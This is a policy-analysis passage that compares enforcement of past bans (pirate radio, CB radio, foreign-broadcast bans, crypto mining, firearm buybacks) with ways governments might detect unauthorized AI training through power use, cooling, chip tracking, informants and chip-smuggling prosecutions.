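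Landlords are much better targets for a large penalty. Suppose an owner gets $500 a month for letting someone put an antenna on the roof. The maximum fine would outweigh a year's rent even if the chance of paying it were only one in 400. The owner also has a building that a court can seize to collect the fine, and loses little by giving up the rent. Shavell's proposal to extend liability to richer parties fits this case well.

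Notices also cost little to send, and most of the 35 New York cases consisted only of notices. The FCC has kept sending them since the Supreme Court's decision. It warned property owners in Cleveland, the Bronx and Brooklyn in September 2026 (Radio Ink, *FCC Pirate Radio Fines Face New Test After SCOTUS Ruling*, 2026) and two more Brooklyn owners in November (Jacobson, *Brooklyn Landlords Warned Over Pirate Radio Operation*, 2026). For the year to September 2025, the agency's report lists only notices to property owners and no fines. That could mean that owners evict the stations as soon as they hear from the FCC, or that nobody follows up. The report does say that stations often go quiet for a while and then return.

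British law goes further, making it a crime to let someone use a building for illegal broadcasting or even to advertise on a pirate station. The maximum penalty for either is two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to Ofcom, the communications regulator. In London, local authorities also tried to keep pirates off the roofs of tower blocks. An Ofcom official told the Hackney Citizen (2015) that the number of pirates in Hackney had fallen significantly. A man who had built pirate stations since he was 12 disagreed, saying many stations that claimed to have moved online were still on FM too.

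### Whether the stations went away

Nobody has published a count of American pirate stations that would settle whether the PIRATE Act worked. Engineers working for the New York broadcasters picked up 76 pirates in and around the city in 2016 and estimated there might be more than 100. The number in Brooklyn had grown by 58% in a year. After the Act passed, David Goren, who has recorded Brooklyn's pirates since 2014, wrote in Urban Omnibus' *Local Frequencies* that their number was holding steady, with perhaps 100 stations across the city. The broadcasters' association asked the FCC to report how many stations its sweeps found and how many went off the air, but the agency's 2026 report gives neither figure.

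The enforcement figures don't show whether the number of pirate stations fell. Notices to property owners fell from 44 in fiscal 2023 to 41 in 2024 and 28 in 2025, and proposed fines fell from 18 in 2024 to 10 in 2025. The agency may have had fewer pirates to pursue, or it may have pursued them less. Figures in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025) have the same problem, since they count British seizures and other operations rather than stations.

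Goren's account suggests why fines alone might achieve little. Many of the Brooklyn stations serve Caribbean immigrants who have few other sources of news and music in their own languages. The stations have existed so long that most listeners no longer think of them as illegal, so few would report one. In 2000, partly in response to piracy, the FCC created a license for low-power community stations, and many pirates outside New York applied for one or moved online. But New York, where piracy was most common, had almost no room for new stations on the FM band, so few of these licenses were available there.

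### Citizens band radio

Citizens band, or CB, is a set of short-range radio channels for the general public. In the 1970s, American users needed a license, had to identify themselves on the air, and could not use high power. Truck drivers took up CB to warn each other about speed traps, and it then became a national craze. Rule-breaking was common enough that Congress's auditors devoted a report to it, *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (GAO, 1975). AP (1977) estimated that 20 million sets were in use and noted that Americans had bought more in 1976 than in the previous 28 years combined.

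Many users never applied for a license. Some did not bother, while others had bought a radio and did not want to wait. FCC commissioner Quello (1976) admitted that long delays had often led people to transmit illegally, and the agency introduced a temporary permit that let buyers start transmitting almost immediately.

CB users who broke the rules gave themselves away by transmitting, just as pirate stations do, but that hardly mattered when there were millions of them. Truckers transmitted from moving trucks for a minute at a time and gave nicknames instead of names. The Knight Institute's *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (2020) reports that the Justice Department's lawyers told the Attorney General the rules were "virtually unenforceable" because the radios were so easy to get and violations so common. The government could seek a court order against a violator, but not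 against millions of them. This was the bad outcome in the earlier example of an agency with a fixed capacity to punish.

The FCC considered requiring each CB radio to send an automatic identifying signal, much as some researchers now propose for AI chips, but it never adopted the requirement. In 1983, it stopped requiring individual licenses. It kept limits on power and equipment, and put more of the burden on manufacturers, who were few enough to regulate. The encyclopedia entry *Citizens Band (CB) Radio* notes that the fad was over by 1983. Walker's *Rebel Convoys* treats the story as a case of civil disobedience changing government policy.

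Legalizing unlicensed CB radio did little harm, because the worst result was noisy channels. A government that thought small training runs were dangerous could not drop a ban on them so easily. But it would face the same pressure to do so if a falling FLOP limit someday turned millions of hobbyists into violators.

### Germany's ban on foreign broadcasts

Many radio receivers contain a circuit that leaks a faint signal. In his 1987 memoir, former MI5 officer Peter Wright described how the British security service used this leak to look for Soviet agents listening to Moscow. The method worked only at short range, so it was better suited to searching for a few spies than to checking a whole country. Even the Austrian inspectors who looked for unlicensed televisions started from a list of households that had not paid.

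Germany banned listening to foreign stations on September 1, 1939, the day it invaded Poland. Listeners faced a term in a penitentiary, or in an ordinary prison in less serious cases, and the court could confiscate the radio. Deliberately spreading foreign news that might weaken the country's resistance could bring the death penalty. The justice minister, Franz Gürtner, had objected that the decree would encourage people to denounce one another.

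By the middle of the war, Germans had around 16 million registered radios. The government had promoted cheap models so that everyone could hear its own broadcasts, and many of these sets could also pick up foreign stations, especially at night. Officials attached cards to the tuning knobs to remind people that listening to foreign stations was a crime.

Courts convicted roughly 700 to 1,000 people a year between 1940 and 1942, according to official statistics used in Michael Hensle's 2003 book. Nobody knows how many people listened. The BBC put its daily German audience at 10 to 15 million in 1944, but it had an interest in a high figure and no way to survey wartime Germany. In the 1990s, Eric Johnson and Karl-Heinz Reuband surveyed elderly Germans about their lives under the Nazis, and around half of those in some cities said they had listened. People may have exaggerated, since having listened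 to the BBC was respectable after the war.

If only 5 million people listened in 1942, a listener's chance of conviction that year was about 1 in 5,000. With a typical sentence of 18 months, the expected punishment was less than three hours in prison. These figures leave out people whom the Gestapo, the secret police, held or sent to concentration camps without a trial, so the real risk was higher. Even if it was ten times higher, the chance of punishment would have been only 1 in 500.

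The Gestapo had no technical means of finding listeners on this scale and relied on the public. Robert Gellately found that denunciations had started roughly three-quarters of the radio cases in its surviving files from several regions. Neighbors heard the BBC's drumbeat signal through the wall, and husbands, wives and tenants reported each other during private quarrels. This is evidence that harsh penalties do not always discourage reports, because a harsher penalty made a report more useful to people who wanted to get rid of somebody. Such reports also filled the files with weak or malicious cases. Johnson found that the Gestapo let many ordinary Germans off with a warning but treated Communists and other suspected opponents much more harshly.

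The decree may have worked better against spreading news than against hearing it, because someone who repeated a BBC report had to trust everyone who heard it. In 1942, the government beheaded 17-year-old Helmuth Hübener for writing and distributing leaflets in Hamburg based on BBC broadcasts. A person who trains a forbidden AI model at home is like the listener, and becomes more like Hübener only if he publishes the model or sells access to it. A government worried mainly about widespread use might accept a ban that works mostly against publishing and selling, but a government that feared the model itself would find out about it only after it had been trained.

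### North Korea's ban on foreign media

North Korea has tried for decades to stop its people from watching and hearing foreign media, using more technology than Germany had. A law of December 2020 punishes watching South Korean films or programs with up to 15 years in a labor camp, and importing or distributing them in quantity with penalties up to death. In 2025 the UN human rights office, which had interviewed more than 300 people who had left the country, reported that the authorities had executed people for distributing foreign media.

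The government backs up these sentences with physical controls and surveillance. Factories and officials fix radios to state stations, and inspectors check that the seals on the radios are intact. The leader of each neighborhood unit watches a few dozen households and reports on them. Special squads search homes, often at night and without a warrant. In some raids, they cut the building's electricity before entering so that any disc would be stuck in the player. People responded by switching to small battery-powered players that also take USB sticks, which are easy to pull out and hide.

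Part of the monitoring is built into North Korean phones and tablets. In 2016, the German security researchers Florian Grunow, Niklaus Schiess and Manuel Lubetzki examined a North Korean tablet called Woolim. It opened a media file only if the file carried a digital signature from the government or came from the tablet itself, so a film copied from a friend would not play. It also took screenshots during use, which the owner could view but not delete. A phone that the BBC examined in 2025 took a screenshot every five minutes. The signature check is a form of interdiction, while the screenshots raise p. In a 2022 report, Schiess and Martyn Williams described North Koreans who had learned to get around the controls, though probably few people have the skills.

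Even so, many people watched. Nat Kretchun and Jane Kim reported in 2012 that, of 250 refugees and travelers interviewed, about half had seen foreign DVDs and roughly a quarter had listened to foreign radio. In later surveys by South Korea's government, more than 80% of those who left between 2016 and 2020 said they had watched foreign videos.

These figures almost certainly overstate how common it is. Most people who escape come from provinces near the Chinese border, where smuggled media are easiest to get, and most are women. Some left because of what they had seen in foreign programs, and others worked with smugglers. People too frightened to watch a forbidden film may also have been too frightened to leave. The surveys also provide little evidence about the 2020 law, because North Korea closed its border that year and the number reaching South Korea fell from about 1,000 in 2019 to fewer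 than 100 in 2021. The few who have escaped since then describe more searches and heavier punishments.

Bribery also weakens the ban, because people with enough money can pay a bribe instead of serving the sentence. Escapees often say they paid an official to drop a case, and the official could ask for a larger bribe when the alternative was a labor camp.

Both dictatorships relied on more than severe penalties, although they could impose penalties that no democracy would accept for the same act. Germany depended on informers, and North Korea added house searches and controls inside the devices. The North Korean device controls are the closest existing parallel to proposals for AI chips that would refuse to run unapproved training. But such controls are easier to impose in North Korea, because the state decides which phones people can buy and can search homes without consent.

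## Cryptocurrency mining and firearms: bans on equipment people already own

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the nearest precedent for banning one use of a computer. Miners race to guess a number that solves a puzzle, and whoever finds it first adds a batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and receives new coins. Each guess has the same tiny chance of winning, so owners earn in proportion to the hours their machines run, and they leave them on day and night at full power.

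### China cuts off the electricity

The Chinese government announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021, and eleven agencies issued a joint notice against it that September. The notice listed mining among the industries "to be eliminated", prohibited new projects, required banks to recover their loans and barred power companies from supplying miners, but it did not make mining itself a crime. According to a summary from the State Council of China, assessments of how well local governments saved energy also began to count their success in stopping new projects.

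Existing miners had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour while they wound down. Sichuan province set the surcharge at 2 yuan, on top of the 0.6 to 0.8 yuan that businesses there normally paid. For a machine that draws 3.5 kilowatts, that would raise the daily power bill from about 59 yuan to 227. Zhejiang province's rules included confiscating the machines. Courts stopped enforcing mining contracts, so a company that sued for 5.3 million yuan in lost mining income got nothing.

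These penalties were mild compared with those for drugs, and the government put more effort into detection. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines the guesses of many machines and shares out the coins. Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains that investigators can trace a miner's connection to the pool back to an account with an electricity company. Jiangsu province found about 4,500 network addresses this way, a fifth of them in public institutions. Together they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kilowatts per address, or about as much as a running electric kettle. Nobody would notice that on a university's electricity bill, so investigators probably found these miners through their network connections.

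Large mining sites closed, but The Block described a growing number of small operations, some in people's homes, that mined other currencies on graphics cards. Forkast reported that the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 still detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, two months after the notice.

### How much mining survived

Mining is usually measured by hashrate, the number of guesses per second. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. The table's figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, as reported in Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) and the Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The later figures come from two reports titled *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, one by Hashrate Index (2025) and one by Philpot (2026).

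| Date | China's share of world Bitcoin mining |
| --- | --- |
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% (145 EH/s) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 12.0% (120 EH/s) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% (115 EH/s) |

The zero is almost certainly wrong. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance located miners by the network addresses that a few pools reported, and those pools handled only about a third of world mining. A miner who connects through a foreign server appears to be abroad. The same data put 3% of world mining in Germany, where the centre's researchers knew of no significant mining. They doubted that anyone could have secretly built a fifth of the world's capacity within a month, and thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had kept running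 and hidden their location until they felt safer.

Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes how the company combines pool data with data on machine sales and the use of mining software. Luxor's figures are estimates too, but other evidence is consistent with them. A report on GulfBase (2025) notes that the machine maker Canaan's sales in China had rebounded fast. A Cambridge survey of 49 mining firms put 75.4% of reported activity in the United States, about twice Luxor's figure, but surveys are less useful here because secret miners, such as those in Xinjiang, are unlikely to respond.

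China's share has fallen since 2021 partly because mining grew elsewhere. China's hashrate is now about 115 EH/s, nearly four times the 30 EH/s that Cambridge reported in September 2021, although newer machines do more work with the same power. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, a figure between Philpot's for modern and older machines, 115 EH/s takes about 2.3 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Some of that power comes from off-grid sources, but it is still hard to believe that local officials know nothing about the mining.

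TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) suggests that officials in remote parts of Xinjiang tolerated miners who kept quiet, until some of them boasted on social media. Inspections followed in December 2025. A former industry executive estimated that the inspections had shut down 400,000 machines and 100 EH/s of computing power, but mining pool data pointed to a lasting loss of only about 20 EH/s. Much of the sudden drop in the network's computing power came from American miners who switched off during a cold snap.

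That smaller figure fits what happened next. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the price of bitcoin fell and world mining shrank by about 9%, while Chinese mining shrank by 21%. If Chinese mining had also shrunk by 9%, it would have been about 18 EH/s larger. Enforcement probably reduced mining in China, but five years after the ban the country was still the third-largest miner in the world.

### Iran's seizures and Kuwait's electricity meters

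Iran licenses some cryptocurrency miners, but it can confiscate unregistered machines and fine their owners up to three times the equipment's value. According to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*, the state electricity company had seized 240,000 machines in three years and believed that 700,000 illegal ones were still running. In 2024 the company offered informants about $20 for each machine they exposed.

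Taken at face value, these figures mean that an illegal machine had roughly a 10% chance of seizure each year. An owner who was caught and fined the maximum would lose four times the machine's value, so the expected penalty was about 40% of its value per year. Mining on Iran's heavily subsidized electricity could easily earn more than that. But the official numbers may be inflated. The company said the 700,000 machines used 2,000 megawatts, enough for about 80 EH/s even on older equipment, while Luxor's estimates for the whole country were below 10 EH/s. The company was also struggling to prevent blackouts, which gave it a reason to blame miners. War damage to Iran's power grid finally drove miners out in early 2026, reducing mining to about 2 EH/s.

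Kuwait got a faster result without a law specifically against mining. Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025) reports that officials had identified about 100 homes used for mining in the southern district of Al-Wafrah, some using up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. Within about a week of the raids, the district's consumption had fallen by 55%. For the heaviest users, p was close to 1 because the electricity ministry could see their consumption on its own meters. In Malaysia, by contrast, many miners steal their power, which keeps it off their meters. Malaysia's national power company detected 13,827 suspected sites and lost more than $1 billion between 2020 and August 2025, according to DW.

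### How far mining resembles AI training

Many hobbyists mined on graphics cards that can also train AI models, until Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, abandoned mining in 2022. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that cannot train a model, but their buildings and power connections are suitable for AI, and publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. Mining and AI training both draw power and give off heat for weeks.

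A miner earns money from the first day, so if inspectors seize his machine after six months, he has still made six months' profit. Someone training a model gets little until the run is nearly finished, so an early raid hurts him much more than it would hurt a miner. But he is less likely than a miner to stop because of an electricity surcharge, unless he is training the model to make money.

Mining also leaves a public trace, because anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from how quickly new blocks of transactions appear. Governments therefore know roughly how much mining is going on even if they cannot find it. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI training. A miner also has to stay connected to the network, but a person with enough hardware in one room can train a model offline from data on a disk, which would have left Jiangsu's investigators with no connection to trace.

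### Asking owners to come forward

Chinese inspectors were looking for machines in use. Electricity use doesn't reveal an unused graphics card or a rifle, so a government that wants to know who owns one usually has to ask. Several governments have tried this with firearms that people had bought legally.

Connecticut tightened its ban on assault weapons, mostly semi-automatic rifles with certain military features, in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Owners could keep their rifles if they registered them by the end of the year. Keeping an unregistered one could bring up to five years in prison, although a first offense by a previously lawful owner could count as a misdemeanor. The state received about 50,000 applications. State police wrote to a couple of hundred people who had tried to comply but whose paperwork arrived late, and told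 them to give up or get rid of the items. The police did not look for owners who had never applied.

New York passed a similar law in January 2013 that made knowingly failing to register punishable by up to a year in jail. The state kept the registration figures secret until a lawsuit forced it to release them in 2015. By then 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons. Several county sheriffs had announced that they would not enforce the law, and prosecutions for failing to register were rare.

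New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms within a month of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shootings, which killed 51 people. It paid owners between 25% and 95% of a gun's standard price, depending on its condition. After the amnesty ended in December, keeping a banned gun could bring up to five years in prison. Owners handed in or modified about 61,000 guns, and the government paid out roughly NZ$100 million. Police have since charged people with possessing prohibited firearms, but those cases include criminals who never had a license, so they are a poor measure of how many lawful owners kept their banned guns.

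Canada began banning what it calls assault-style firearms in 2020 and has since outlawed about 2,500 types. Knowingly possessing one without authorization carries up to ten years in prison, but an amnesty has protected existing owners from the start. Individuals could claim compensation from January to March 2026. The Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026) reports that about 38,000 owners declared 67,000 guns. The final count was slightly above 68,000. The government had budgeted for 136,000, according to Unpublished's *67,000 firearms declared under Liberals' 'buy back' program* (2026).

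The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) reports that businesses brought the Canadian total to more than 142,000. A shop has sales records and can no longer sell its banned guns, so it gains little by keeping them. A company that rents out AI chips would probably be similarly willing to declare them, but a hobbyist might not.

Canada cannot yet prosecute anyone just for keeping a gun that its amnesty covers. The amnesty was due to end on October 30, 2026, but the government extended it until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the ban (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*).

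### The missing denominator

The table compares the number of guns declared with estimates of how many there were. The Canadian row covers individuals only.

| Scheme | Payment | Estimated stock | Declared, handed in or modified | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connecticut, 2013 | No | 372,000 | 50,000 | 13% |
| New York, 2013–14 | No | about 1 million | 44,500 | 4% |
| New Zealand, 2019 | Yes | 55,000–240,000 | 61,000 | 25% to over 100% |
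| Canada, 2026 | Yes | 150,000–518,000 | 68,000 | 13–45% |

The declared numbers are fairly solid, because officials counted applications or guns, but the total stocks are guesses. Connecticut's comes from the legislature's research office in 2011, and New York's from gun-industry estimates. In New Zealand, owners handed in or modified more guns than the lowest estimate of the stock. In Canada, the government provided the lower figure and the firearms industry the higher one, both before the list of banned types grew by about 1,000. Opponents of a law may be tempted to choose a high estimate, which makes the law look futile, and supporters a low one, which makes it look easy to carry out.

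These governments had to guess because they had never recorded who owned most of the guns. Canada abolished its registry of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012. Sales figures don't reliably show who owns guns now, because guns break, move elsewhere and change hands privately. Whether a rifle counts as an assault weapon can also depend on its grip or stock, which owners may replace. *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's Reporter, October 2026) described records showing that owners had surrendered fewer than half of Canada's banned guns. If the 41% refers to the 68,000 guns from individuals, the total would be about 166,000, close to the government's old estimate and far below the industry's.

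If Canadians owned 150,000 of these guns, 82,000 remain undeclared. If they owned 518,000, then 450,000 remain undeclared, and the same police force would have to look for more than five times as many. Enforcement was easier in New Zealand for the roughly 14,000 military-style guns that already required a special permit, because police could visit owners who had not come forward. A government that expects to restrict graphics cards would benefit from recording sales now, while owners have no reason to hide their purchases.

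### Paying people to comply

Suppose an owner values a gun or graphics card at V, the government offers a payment C for it, and keeping it carries an expected penalty of p × F. A purely self-interested owner gives it up if:

C + p × F > V

The payment is certain, so its value does not depend on p. Suppose V is $2,000 and F is equivalent to a loss of $300,000. Without payment, p has to exceed 0.67%. A government payment of $1,500 reduces that threshold to a quarter, or 0.17%.

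The firearm results fit this only loosely. New Zealand collected at least a quarter of its banned guns, a larger share than either American state registered. But if the industry's estimate is right, Canadians declared only 13%, the same as in Connecticut. Connecticut and New York also required much less of owners, who could keep their guns by filling in a form, and most still refused. They may have feared that the state would use the list to take their guns later, or objected to the law on principle, and a payment may not change either view. New Zealand also acted right after a massacre, when public support for the ban was unusually strong.

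A closer comparison is the American ban on bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2019 the federal government told owners to destroy them or hand them in. It offered no payment, and anyone who kept one faced up to ten years in prison. The government estimated that Americans had bought between 280,000 and 520,000, but individual owners handed in fewer than a thousand around the deadline. Others may have destroyed theirs at home, which would have left no record.

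Canada's offer to pay gun owners was weaker than it looked. NOTO's *Important Notice for Firearms Owners* warned that payment would be mainly first come, first served and would depend on available funds. Owners could also reasonably wait to see whether the Supreme Court would overturn the ban. Local politics may also have mattered. Alberta's government openly opposed the program, and the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) lists 7,334 guns declared in Alberta and 15,600 in British Columbia, which has a similar population.

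Buying back a million graphics cards at $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, as much as checking a million owners for two years at the earlier assumption of $1,000 per owner per year. The owners most likely to refuse are those who value their cards most, including anyone planning a forbidden training run, but the buyback could still help catch them. If half the owners sold their cards and inspectors kept making 10,000 random visits a year, each remaining owner's annual chance of a visit would double from 1% to 2%. That gain would disappear if the sellers could use the money to buy newer cards, so the government would have to restrict sales first.

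## How likely unauthorized AI training is to be caught

Chips that are training a model draw power and need cooling, unlike a stored rifle. Whether this reveals them depends mostly on how many there are. An H100 running in a data center draws about a kilowatt, so a cluster at the strictest proposed limit, 16 H100-equivalents, draws about as much as two home chargers for electric cars.

Nobody has measured p for a ban on AI training, because no government has enforced one. The best substitutes are engineering estimates of how small a data center must be to blend in with other buildings, and the American record of catching people who smuggle AI chips to China.

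### Cooling towers and power bills

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so it needs more cooling equipment as it adds chips. Koopmanschap and Barten examine what an outsider could see of data centers of three sizes. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet it may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks unusual from above.

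An owner can cool 1,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or on a pad. Some hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container cooled by outdoor units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and planes take sharper pictures than satellites, but they too show only the outside.

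The last column below uses the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 29 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 4 months |
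| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

Reliable satellite detection seems to end near 10 megawatts, about 625 times the size of the strictest cluster limit. That figure comes from a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images, and it found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. With only four small facilities in the test, a program that could find half of such facilities would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. Intelligence agencies may also do better than researchers using public images. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that an owner who tries to hide a facility might succeed even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

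Inspectors who find a building still won't know what its chips are computing. The largest facility in the table could pass the 10^24 limit in little more than a day, so inspectors would have to know about it and be watching its chips before the run began.

Power records can also reveal a training cluster, because it draws a steady load while most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night. A power company can easily see a steady 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals also draw loads like this, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mining sites that American officials have identified. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers among whom a 100-kilowatt load would not stand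 out.

Suppose a country has a million customers with steady loads of around 100 kilowatts, and 100 of them are forbidden clusters. Suppose also that a program using power records recognizes 90% of the clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers. Inspectors would then get a list of about 10,100 addresses, 90 of which have forbidden clusters. More than 99% of their visits would find nothing illegal, but at $1,000 a visit the whole search would cost only about $10 million. However, nobody has shown that a program can get false alarms down to 1%.

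A power company could find a 16-kilowatt cluster in a house the way Kuwait found its home miners, because a steady 16 kilowatts is about 13 times what an average American household uses. It would probably overlook the same cluster in a workshop or an office. No utility would notice one or two graphics cards anywhere, since they draw less power than a typical electric heater.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls clusters of about 8 H100-equivalents "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them in the world. Deterrence requires only finding a fair share of them in one country, which is much easier if power companies cooperate. But small clusters can also be used to develop methods for larger models. According to earlier work that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading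 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than one of these clusters has.

### Following the chips instead

A government could also start from chip sales. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Locating the chips is harder. In a project that looked only for large sites, Epoch AI identified data centers holding 15% of the total.

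Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A million chips are enough for 62,500 clusters of 16.

Unlike satellite surveillance, chip tracking does not get much worse as clusters shrink. If inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a registered building, the size of a buyer's order makes little difference, whether it is 10,000 chips or 16. They then have to search only for chips sold before the tracking began. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers, because so few companies make the chips. Another reason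 to track chips is that training spread over many small sites would be harder to find than the same hardware in one building.

None of these figures covers consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Shops have sold these cards for years with no record of who has them now, so for home hardware a government would start roughly where Canada started with rifles.

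### People who talk, buy and publish

Some clues to unauthorized training depend more on how many people take part than on how much power the run uses. People have to buy the chips, set them up, write the code and fix what breaks, and any of them may reveal the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programs among the measures governments could use soonest, because they need no new technology. How well these programs work is unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

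As with employees who report pirated software, the risk of a report grows with the number of people who know, and it also grows with time. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting a run in a given year, a team of 50 that finishes in three months faces a 22% chance of a report, and three friends who need two years face 11%. The team could have several hundred times as much hardware but only twice the risk, because the friends' project takes eight times as long.

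Large purchases also attract attention. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which, according to prosecutors, three men used phony buyers in Thailand to order 750 servers for $170 million, most of them containing chips that needed a license for export to China. A company's own compliance checks stopped the sale, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes adding certified distributors and approved shipping companies. Someone who buys second-hand graphics cards one at a time would avoid all of these checks.

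The finished model may also lead investigators to its owner. Anyone who sells access to it has to find customers, and Scher expects some people who reject a ban on principle to publish their results or hold events. Investigators can search for such signs cheaply. These clues raise p, but they appear too late to help stop the training.

### Protecting and paying informants

Laws that protect AI whistleblowers mostly apply to staff at well-known companies. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An engineer on a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore not qualify. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection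 Act, a bill from May 2025, would protect employees and contractors of AI developers across the United States.

These measures protect informants from retaliation but don't pay them. The usual model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion since 2011. At those percentages, the informants' cases must have brought in between $7 billion and $22 billion. A bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025 would create a similar program for illegal chip exports. CNAS also suggests letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

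At the SEC's rates, an informant who exposes a company that pays $50 million would receive $5 million to $15 million, enough to make up for a lost career. If the violator has only $200,000, the reward would be at most $60,000, and the SEC pays nothing when penalties are $1 million or less. A fixed reward from public funds would solve that problem but attract more false reports. It also would not help catch someone who works alone.

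### Smuggled chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A person who deliberately breaks the rules can get 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, can also impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the goods.

In its first report on the problem, CNAS (2023) expected smugglers to get hundreds of chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands. Its central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, or about a third of China's computing power for AI at the central estimate. Smuggling grew even though the 20-year maximum sentence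 was in force the whole time. This was partly because the United States tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2025, which made banned chips more valuable in China.

Prosecutors took a while to respond. A US attorney described a Houston businessman's conviction in late 2025 as the first ever in a case of AI chip smuggling, according to KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas. The main American cases so far are:

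| Case | Announced | What prosecutors describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips exported |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100 chips exported, two further shipments stopped |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | March 2026 | Two large orders, both of which failed |
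| Supermicro employees and a contractor | March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company, at least $510 million of them sent on to China |
| Earthmade Computer, California | October 2026 | $300 million of servers exported |

The accused in the Supermicro case include a co-founder of the server maker, who has pleaded not guilty. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

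### What share of smuggling leads to charges

As an input to its estimate, Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected about 25% of smuggled computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based the figure partly on research on tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%.

Criminal charges provide a more direct measure. In Epoch AI's list of known cases, the Supermicro servers amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the ALX, Janford and Hao Global chips to about 3,500 combined. Together, these cases account for 22% of the estimated total, or between 9% and 50% across the estimate's range. Including the later Earthmade case would add two or three percentage points.

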